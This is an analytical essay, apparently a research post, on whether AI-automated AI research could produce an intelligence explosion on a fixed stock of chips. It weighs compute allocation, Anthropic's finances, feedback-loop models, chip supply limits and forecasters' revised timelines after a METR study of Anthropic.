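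There are signs of this pressure. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Anthropic's models, have been encouraging staff to use in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic has warned investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

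According to the earlier formula and Anthropic's first-half accounts, the company had to use 28% of its compute for paying customers to break even. If its prices halved and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 56%. If they fell by more than about 72%, it could not break even however it divided its compute. AI prices have fallen that much before, and a company can survive such falls only if its costs fall too.

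Rapid progress might protect margins for a while. A company whose models improve faster than rivals can copy them sells something nobody else does, and customers have paid high prices for the best coding models. Anthropic's margins widened during 2025 and 2026 even though cheaper models kept arriving. The chip shortage probably helped, because a rival with no spare capacity has little reason to cut prices.

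By the same argument, research and revenue are hard to separate. OpenAI's sales stalled for two months after one disappointing model. A company that neglected research to earn more from its existing models could soon lose that revenue too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop", at the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

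A laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have to decide whether to sell access to its best model, since competitors could learn from the outputs. Keeping the model for its own research would protect its lead, but the laboratory would then have to earn its income from an older model, which rivals could match sooner.

### Cutting off every customer

The extreme version of that choice is to serve no customers. In the hypothetical laboratory, this raises research compute from 60 units to 100, a factor of 1.67. With an elasticity of two-thirds, research goes about 1.4 times as fast.

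The laboratory can make this gain only once. After it has moved all its chips from customers to research, any further acceleration has to come from better algorithms. The gain would be smaller for Anthropic, which already uses about two-thirds of its compute for research. Using all of it would make research about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI used half of its compute for research in 2025, so the same change would make its research about 1.6 times as fast.

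Without customers, Anthropic would lose all of its revenue. The table shows how long its savings would then last under different assumptions. It would not need to pay for sales and marketing, which would have taken about $3.3 billion in the third quarter at the first-half rate, and the $2 billion donation charge used no cash. But its commitments are about to rise. The last two rows assume costs of about $80 billion in the first year and $112 billion a year after that, as in the case of flat revenue.

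| Costs without any customers | Starting funds | How long the funds last |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter costs, unchanged | $132 billion | 7.5 quarters |
| Third-quarter costs, less sales costs and the donation charge | $132 billion | about 11 quarters |
| Rising commitments | $132 billion | about 6 quarters |
| Rising commitments, with the money from the November share sales | $239 billion | about 10 quarters |

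On these figures, the need to stay solvent would not stop an explosion that lasted weeks or a few months. Three months without customers would cost Anthropic about $20 billion in the first year, which it could pay from savings. If the explosion took three years, the company would run out of money before it ended unless investors supplied more.

The company would also gain little, because six quarters of research at 1.3 times the usual speed yield less than six months of extra progress. It would then have no revenue, no savings and more than $100 billion of bills a year. Cutting off customers makes sense only if the managers expect AI to become far more valuable before the money runs out, or if they think a small lead over a rival is worth almost any price.

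The money might run out sooner than the table suggests, because lenders would pull back before it was all spent. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line, and Hindustan Times reports that three of its suppliers (Amazon, Broadcom and Google) have agreed to lend it as much as $77 billion more through convertible notes. But a company that had just given up its revenue could find it hard to raise anything beyond what its contracts guaranteed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also lose their income from reselling Claude, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A laboratory that could convincingly claim to be close to an intelligence explosion might still find backers, but there is no precedent for estimating how many.

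Managers would more likely start with the customers who bring in the least revenue. If Anthropic ended free access, it would lose little immediate revenue and could give research up to 11% more compute, enough to speed up research by about 7%. OpenAI did something similar in the spring of 2026, when it shut its video app Sora and moved the chips to other uses. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, cites this as an example of a chip shortage forcing companies to choose. Several laboratories had also told him they feared they had bought too little compute, only months after talk of an AI bubble.

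Even unprofitable customers are useful. Some free users become subscribers, and Anthropic told investors that it plans to improve its models through customer feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol found some of its savings by studying OpenAI's real traffic to find overloaded or underused chips. A laboratory with no customers would need another way to learn where its models fail at ordinary work, perhaps by having its AI researchers use them and report the faults.

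## Can revenue buy enough chips to keep progress accelerating?

Growing sales, and the investment they attract, pay for more chips. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to better models, and better models bring in more revenue. This loop could sustain itself and speed up AI progress even if AI systems did no research themselves. It would not count as a software-driven intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with a fixed number of chips.

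Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop at two scales. A single company buys chips with its revenue and can buy more without much effect on their price. The world as a whole buys chips out of total economic output, and getting more of them requires building more factories. The loop is currently much stronger for a single company than for the world.

### How several loops reinforce one another

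In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when several feedback loops together make growth accelerate. Their model is a network of research sectors in which ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones equation. Two kinds of feedback counteract this. In technological feedback, progress in one sector can make research in others more productive. In economic feedback, higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two together outweigh the diminishing returns.

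Feedback loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough together. Growth stays steady if a sector's yearly improvement rises by 1% each time the sector gets 1% better. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, while 1% better chips raise it by 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. Either sector alone falls short of the required 1%. But if both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With many sectors and unequal links, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these percentages exceeds 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

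Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a point at which the equations give infinite output. No real economy could reach that point, so the result is best read as a forecast of very fast growth. Bottlenecks did not change this outcome as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

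Like the Jones equation, models of this kind usually set no limit on how much research can happen at once. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, such a limit probably wouldn't prevent automated research from producing a technological explosion, but it could delay the explosion.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and they don't measure speed. Producing more chips has the highest odds but is probably the slowest of the three, because it needs new factories.

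### Adding up three loops

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to an AI developer, or a whole economy, that accumulates algorithms, data and chips. The condition for acceleration reduces to a sum of three terms. In the notation of the earlier test, it is

(λ/β) × ρ × κ + η × (τ + δ) + (λ/β) × *s* × κ × η > 1

As before, λ/β is the return to research, ρ the response of research effort to capability, and κ the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The new symbol η is the response of revenue to capability. The responses of capability to training compute and to data are τ and δ, and *s* is the combined elasticity of research effort with respect to experiments and internal inference.

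The first term is the software loop on fixed chips. The second is revenue spent on training compute and data, which make models more capable without new algorithms. The third is revenue spent on chips for experiments and internal inference, which help researchers find better algorithms.

Nobody has measured all of these quantities, and Cunningham and colleagues leave that to future work. The table uses assumed values, some taken from earlier estimates. The return to research is 1, and both κ and τ are 6.5. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by 3%, the lower of the two earlier estimates. Chips account for two-thirds of research effort, and the contribution of data is set at zero.

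The remaining question is how capability affects revenue. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 149 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at leading companies grows around threefold a year. At that rate, revenue would have grown by about 9% for each of the 17 points between the two models.

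| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software on fixed chips | 1 × 0.03 × 6.5 | 0.195 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.09 × 6.5 | 0.585 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 1 × ⅔ × 6.5 × 0.09 | 0.390 |
| Total | | 1.170 |

No single loop or pair of loops reaches 1, but the total is above 1. Without even the weak software loop, progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

The total would fall below 1 if each point added less than about 7.4% to revenue, which is only slightly lower than the 9% figure. That figure is probably too high, since it is based on attributing all revenue growth to better models, including sales to customers who have only just found a use for AI. It is also partly circular, because if a company grows at a steady rate and the loops account for all of its growth, the total must be exactly 1. A total close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that progress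 is accelerating.

### Do chips grow as fast as revenue?

The formula also assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new chips. This would hold exactly if a company always spent the same fraction of its revenue on chips and their price stayed constant. If the increase in chips is smaller, the second and third terms shrink in proportion. In the example, the total falls below 1 if 1% more revenue buys less than about 0.83% more chips.

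Rising prices can easily have this effect. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a company doubles its revenue and its chip budget while prices rise by 30%, it gets only 54% more chips. That is a response of about 0.62, which would bring the example's total down to 0.8.

The response is similar in Anthropic's accounts. Its annualised revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is roughly 0.6% more compute for each 1% more revenue. But its revenue also rose much faster than the example assumes, which matters because the loop depends on the product of the two responses. The company also books most of its chips more than a year ahead, so its spending may be lagging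 behind its sales.

Investors also finance a large part of AI companies' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that η could instead measure how much a better model adds to a company's whole budget, including the money it can raise. The loop could then be stronger than sales alone imply, since an impressive model may attract far more investment than revenue. It would also be less stable, because investors can change their minds before customers do.

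Chips have also historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a constant budget buys more compute over time. The gain is larger for some uses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. Companies may therefore find it easier to expand serving and internal inference than training.

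### How long new chips take to arrive

For the industry as a whole, the supply of chips depends on how fast manufacturers can make them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

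Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than the supply of processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026. Limits like these can ease quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips. The combined computing power of those shipments grew faster, doubling, because the newer chips were more powerful.

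Expanding a company's compute much further takes years. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated how long the wait is at different levels of investment.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
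| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, mainly because the equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Building a new factory takes two and a half to three years, and getting permits can add years to that. Some data centres are built much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can open very large sites one building at a time.

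Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait for results. Investors want to see a return before they commit more. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If companies instead scale up in steps and wait for the results of each, longer waits mean slower growth. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

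The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by 2026. The forecast started with the value of OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI then planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Much of that money went to capacity that suppliers had already planned or built, so the increase is not strong evidence of how quickly the industry can add factories.

A constant delay slows each turn of the loop but doesn't change whether the three terms add up to more than 1. But a delay that lengthens as projects grow can cancel the acceleration. Local opposition adds to the delays. American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist.

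These delays make the economic loop much slower than the software loop. A company can start using a better algorithm within months, while an order that requires a new chip factory may take about five years to fill. If AI software began to improve explosively next year, few of the chips bought with the resulting revenue would arrive in time to affect the first year of improvement.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

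An AI company can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking over chips that others would have used. In Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, Josh You estimated how much room there was for this. Manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million were in use if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

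OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the working total. Josh You judged that the five leading developers together used less than half. Epoch's later estimates of those five developers' fleets, cited above, total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million or about half of 12 million. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

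The leading AI companies were already gaining share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled each year. If two companies with a fifth of that stock kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% after five. If the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's latest estimate, the two would need all of it in less than four years.

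The leading AI companies would have to slow down before then, because other buyers also need chips, including rivals with large budgets such as Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Once the leaders have gained as much share as they can, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. A company that earns more revenue then no longer gets proportionally more chips, and higher revenue across the industry mostly raises chip prices until new factories open.

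You does not expect progress to stop when this happens. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and newer chips would be better. Companies could also go on finding better algorithms with the compute they had.

### When AI spending reaches the size of the economy

The industry could try to keep up the old pace by spending much more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the five largest cloud and internet companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, mostly to expand their data centres. These companies can no longer easily pay for such growth out of current earnings. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their investment was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

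Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The researcher You calculates that if leading developers could no longer gain share, investment would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually, even after allowing for better chips. If investment doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and about equal the world's current annual output by 2034.

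*Slowdown After 2028* reached a similar conclusion in 2025, arguing that funding could not sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Cunningham and colleagues mention another version of the argument, that AI investment could "run out of GDP", and credit it to a forthcoming paper by Basil Halperin.

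AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly since 2025 but is still small compared with this investment. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what the five cloud and internet companies were expected to invest in 2026. This comparison makes AI revenue look somewhat too small, because those companies also earn money from other AI customers and use many of the chips themselves.

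A company's revenue can triple while the economy hardly grows, because customers pay for AI with money they would have spent on something else. That can continue only until AI takes up a large share of spending. After that, revenue can keep growing quickly only if AI makes the whole economy grow, and there is little sign so far that it does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

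The worked example gives a very different result if economic output replaces revenue. If the index kept rising by 12 points a year, as it did between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, an extra 0.8% of output over three years would be about 0.02% per point. The two terms that depend on buying chips would then total about 0.002, compared with 0.975 before. The software loop, at 0.195, would make up nearly all of the total.

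This calculation rests on the executives' predictions about firms much like today's, so it is not a forecast for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Output should respond more strongly to capability as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues get explosive growth partly because their simulation adds automation outside software research. The economic loop could therefore become strong enough to keep progress accelerating, but only after AI spreads through the economy. If AI instead advances mainly in narrow skills such as optimising code, which Cunningham and colleagues think more likely at first, algorithms could improve quickly while the economy supplied few extra chips.

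### What slower compute growth would do

How much would progress suffer if the supply of chips could not keep up? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this using METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. In their model, more compute helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate,

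growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and a return to research of 0.95, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon nearly eight times as long. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, so a doubling that used to take seven months takes 14.

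The formula works only if γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off slightly at the top. Adjusting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size improved the fit. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

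They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information had reported. In this forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than if the trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

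In a version of the model that allows for the gains from compute to level off, AI that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The dates are probably too late. They come from a trend over 2019–2025 in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. If that continues, models could reach some of these milestones before compute growth slows, and there would be little delay.

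The model also leaves out two feedback loops that could change the result. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, which rules out a software-driven explosion. If AI systems doing research can make up for some of the missing experiments, the delays would be shorter. Whitfill and colleagues also take the growth of compute as given, but in practice it depends partly on revenue. If models improved more slowly, companies would earn less than planned and order fewer chips, which would slow progress further.

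## How fast and how far do the models say progress would go?

Once AI systems do most of the research, progress might never accelerate, it might accelerate for a while and then stall, or it might keep accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. The table gives an invented example of each, showing how many months each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes.

| Doubling | Never accelerates | Accelerates, then stalls | Accelerates to the limit |
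|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 3rd | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| 4th | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| 5th | 29 | 15 | 4 |
| 6th | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Total | 11.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |

In all three cases, AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency makes research twice as fast. In the case where progress never accelerates, each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the one before. In the case where progress accelerates until it reaches the limit, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much. In the middle case, each takes 1.5 times as much up to the third doubling and 3 times as much after that, perhaps because the easy improvements have run out.

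If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, even an endless series of them would take only 48 months. Real software has limits, so the doublings must eventually stop. If the limit were a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, progress would reach it after 45 months.

The two accelerating paths are identical for more than two years. Someone measuring progress during that time would see it speeding up, but could not tell from the speed alone whether it was about to stall.

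### Can progress become infinitely fast?

Many economic models of AI research produce infinite capability at a definite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which assumptions lead to this. He starts from the Jones equation and supposes that AI does all the research, so that the amount of research labour equals the compute used for it, *C*, times algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Leaving out a constant, this gives

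rate of change of *A* = *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Efficiency grows exponentially if the exponent on *A* is exactly 1, and becomes infinite in finite time if the exponent is higher. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β, that is, whenever the return to research is above 1.

Ord holds compute constant and does not divide it between uses. In his equation, halving the AI researchers' chips delays an explosion but cannot prevent one. With a λ of 0.5, for example, every stage takes 41% longer. The result changes if experiments are a separate input. With Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut, the exponent on *A* falls to 1 + λ/3 − β, so an explosion requires a return to research above 3.

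Ord criticizes these equations mainly for treating improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a better system before that system can help build the next one. He calls the time it takes to finish each system the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If every gain immediately helped to produce the next, efficiency would become infinite after exactly one year. If the company could put its gains to use only four times a year, efficiency would reach about 3.7 by then. With one update a year, it would reach 2, and then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years. That growth is much faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

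Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires infinitely many generations in finite time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth never becomes infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is.

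Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that supplies its tools and instructions, take only seconds. But these loops improve a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

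Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have three phases if generation times have a minimum. Progress would speed up while AI replaced people and shortened each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. For example, if the minimum were three months and each generation made algorithms three times as efficient, efficiency would grow 81-fold a year in the steady phase. Low estimates of the current rate are about threefold a year.

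How a laboratory divides its chips affects the generation time, although Ord does not model this. In the invented laboratory, a final training run on 10 units might take three months. With 20 units, the same run could take six weeks. But if the extra 10 units came from experiments, experiments would have 35 units instead of 45 and, with an elasticity of 0.9, research would slow by about 20%. The laboratory would train new AI researchers twice as often, but each generation would include fewer new discoveries.

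Ord also warns against inferring the path of progress from a few measurements. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the measure would never become infinite, even if that pattern continued. The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could become infinite because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

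Progress could be fast and dangerous even if it stopped accelerating. Ord points out that an AI company that did everything ten times as fast would make a decade of progress each year.

### How many years of progress would fit into one?

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates how much progress better software alone could bring once AI does all AI research. Its model has three main inputs.

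| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after full automation, compared with the recent past | 2 to 32 times |
| Return to research | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 powers of ten in efficiency |

If effective training compute normally grows tenfold a year, reaching the limits would take 6 to 16 years at the ordinary pace. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

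Much of this could happen without any self-sustaining acceleration. If software supplies half of normal progress, software research has to go six times as fast to bring three years of total progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to bring ten. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the range from 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up lies above 6, and 17% lies above 20. The initial speed-up alone would therefore give almost the same odds, if research kept up its new pace for a year.

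That makes the result sensitive to the supply of experiments. The model holds the total number of chips fixed but does not divide them between AI researchers, experiments and training, so a shortage of chips for experiments affects the result only through the initial speed-up and the return to research. With a thousand times the research labour, the tenfold speed-up calculated earlier for a substitution exponent of −0.2 would bring five years of progress in one year, and the nearly fivefold speed-up for −0.4 would bring about two and a half years of progress.

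The return to research depends on the same assumption. If the return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1 but only an 8% chance of exceeding 3, the threshold under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because Davidson had already lowered his estimates of the return to allow for fixed hardware.

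The distance to the limits matters most for the largest explosions. If the limits were only six years of ordinary progress away, no explosion could bring ten years' worth. The estimate of this distance comes largely from interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In reply to a reader, one author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

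### When chips limit experiments, judgement has to improve

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives experiments a more central role. It separates two skills that AI needs to replace researchers, coding and research taste. Coding usually comes first and lets a company set up and run experiments faster. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions, select the right experiments and learn from the results.

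Better coding helps less and less in this model because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Better research taste avoids this limit because it makes every experiment more valuable without using more chips. The fastest explosions therefore usually come from what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability take less time than the one before.

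This happens only if taste improves faster than research gets harder. Suppose that, each time software becomes twice as efficient, AI researchers learn 50% more from an experiment. If further improvements also become 40% harder to find, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7%. If they become 60% harder, it falls by about 6%. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, taste improves fast enough in 38% of simulations. In many of the others, AI still becomes superintelligent quickly because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

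In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 43% chance within three years. In his own forecast, he raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, which he thought could matter within a year. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

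The group has since added a limit like the one Ord describes. Until 2026, its model let AI researchers benefit from new algorithms without waiting for a company to train an AI with them. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspects there are more such delays that nobody has thought of. He gives a 25% chance that they would make the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything take at least six months.

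The model now tracks the compute for training and for research, so the group can change either and see how progress responds. Using this method, the group estimated that a cap on research compute would slow progress far more than Anthropic's six-week delay.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight. This simpler model assumes that compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, so it doesn't test what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035 and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold.

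Those efficiency gains average only about two- to sixfold a year over the nine years from 2026, which is within the range of current estimates for algorithmic progress. The author concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even without the superhuman research taste that drives the fastest scenarios. A company that can keep adding chips for another decade can get very far without an intelligence explosion.

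### Why an acceleration may be brief

Equations like the one Ord starts from have constant exponents, so once progress begins to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, it keeps accelerating forever. If these exponents, or elasticities, change over time, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, the result could instead be a growth spurt like the one in the middle column of the first table.

One reason is that AI may be able to improve only some algorithms. Suppose that half of the computing power used in training goes to steps that AI can speed up, and that AI doubles the speed of those steps three times. Training becomes 33% more efficient the first time, 20% the second and 11% the third. By Amdahl's law, training could never become more than twice as efficient as at the start. The loop would weaken even though AI was still improving its part of the work as quickly as before.

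Other algorithms have little room to improve. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, raising that to 75% makes it 50% faster, and going from 75% to 90% adds another 20%. Using the full chip would then add only 11%. Some of the savings that GPT-5.6 Sol found by rewriting OpenAI's low-level code are probably of this kind. They free chips for other work, but OpenAI cannot keep finding them at the same rate once the code is close to its limit.

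Easy gains also tend to run out first. Cunningham and Shetty described this pattern in 2026 with a model of apple-picking. If an AI system can reach 64 improvements and finds half of the remaining ones each month, it finds 32 in the first month, 16 in the second and 8 in the third. A more capable system could reach improvements that the old one missed, so each new model might start another burst of progress. Progress would keep accelerating only if new models brought enough new improvements within reach, quickly enough, to replace the ones already found. The agents in METR's experiment with a small language model also ran out of easy gains, but the experiment did not let them build better successors.

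Efficiency gains could also accelerate without making models much more capable. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a hard ceiling on what a model can do, under which a company could train the same model with less and less computing power but couldn't train a better one. The more efficient models could still do more research because the company could run more of them, provided it had chips left for their experiments.

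An explosion might also stop at the limits of one approach to AI. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same chips. Training data could set another limit, since it leaves out much of what people know but never write down. If either limit applies, superhuman AI researchers could run out of improvements long before reaching any limit set by physics, and would then need a different approach or more chips.

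### What forecasters expect

In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 8%.

Progress has since sped up faster than many specialists expected. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

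METR's broader estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, runs from about 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

The report does not show that Anthropic could have sped up without more chips. The company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, and METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out that extra experiments contributed. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding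 up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

The figures are consistent with a research process in which chips matter more than labour. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If labour has a third of the weight in research, that raises research effort only about 2.3-fold. This is similar to the roughly 2.8-fold speedup in algorithmic progress needed to explain the observed acceleration, if algorithms supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and the contribution from training compute stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because staff estimated their own productivity with the newest model, while METR measured progress over a year.

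The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's report. All of its forecasters now expect an AI that can fully replace human AI researchers during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes these forecasts and reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had put the chance of an acceleration like the recent one at only about 4%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are now treating the fastest scenario as the most likely one.

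These forecasts share a lot of evidence. The METR report was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's revision, so the new forecasts do not independently support METR's findings. They also assume that the company keeps getting more chips, and an early date for full automation does not show whether progress would then accelerate with a fixed number of chips.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes in practice. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project's team, or by extrapolating METR's time horizon.

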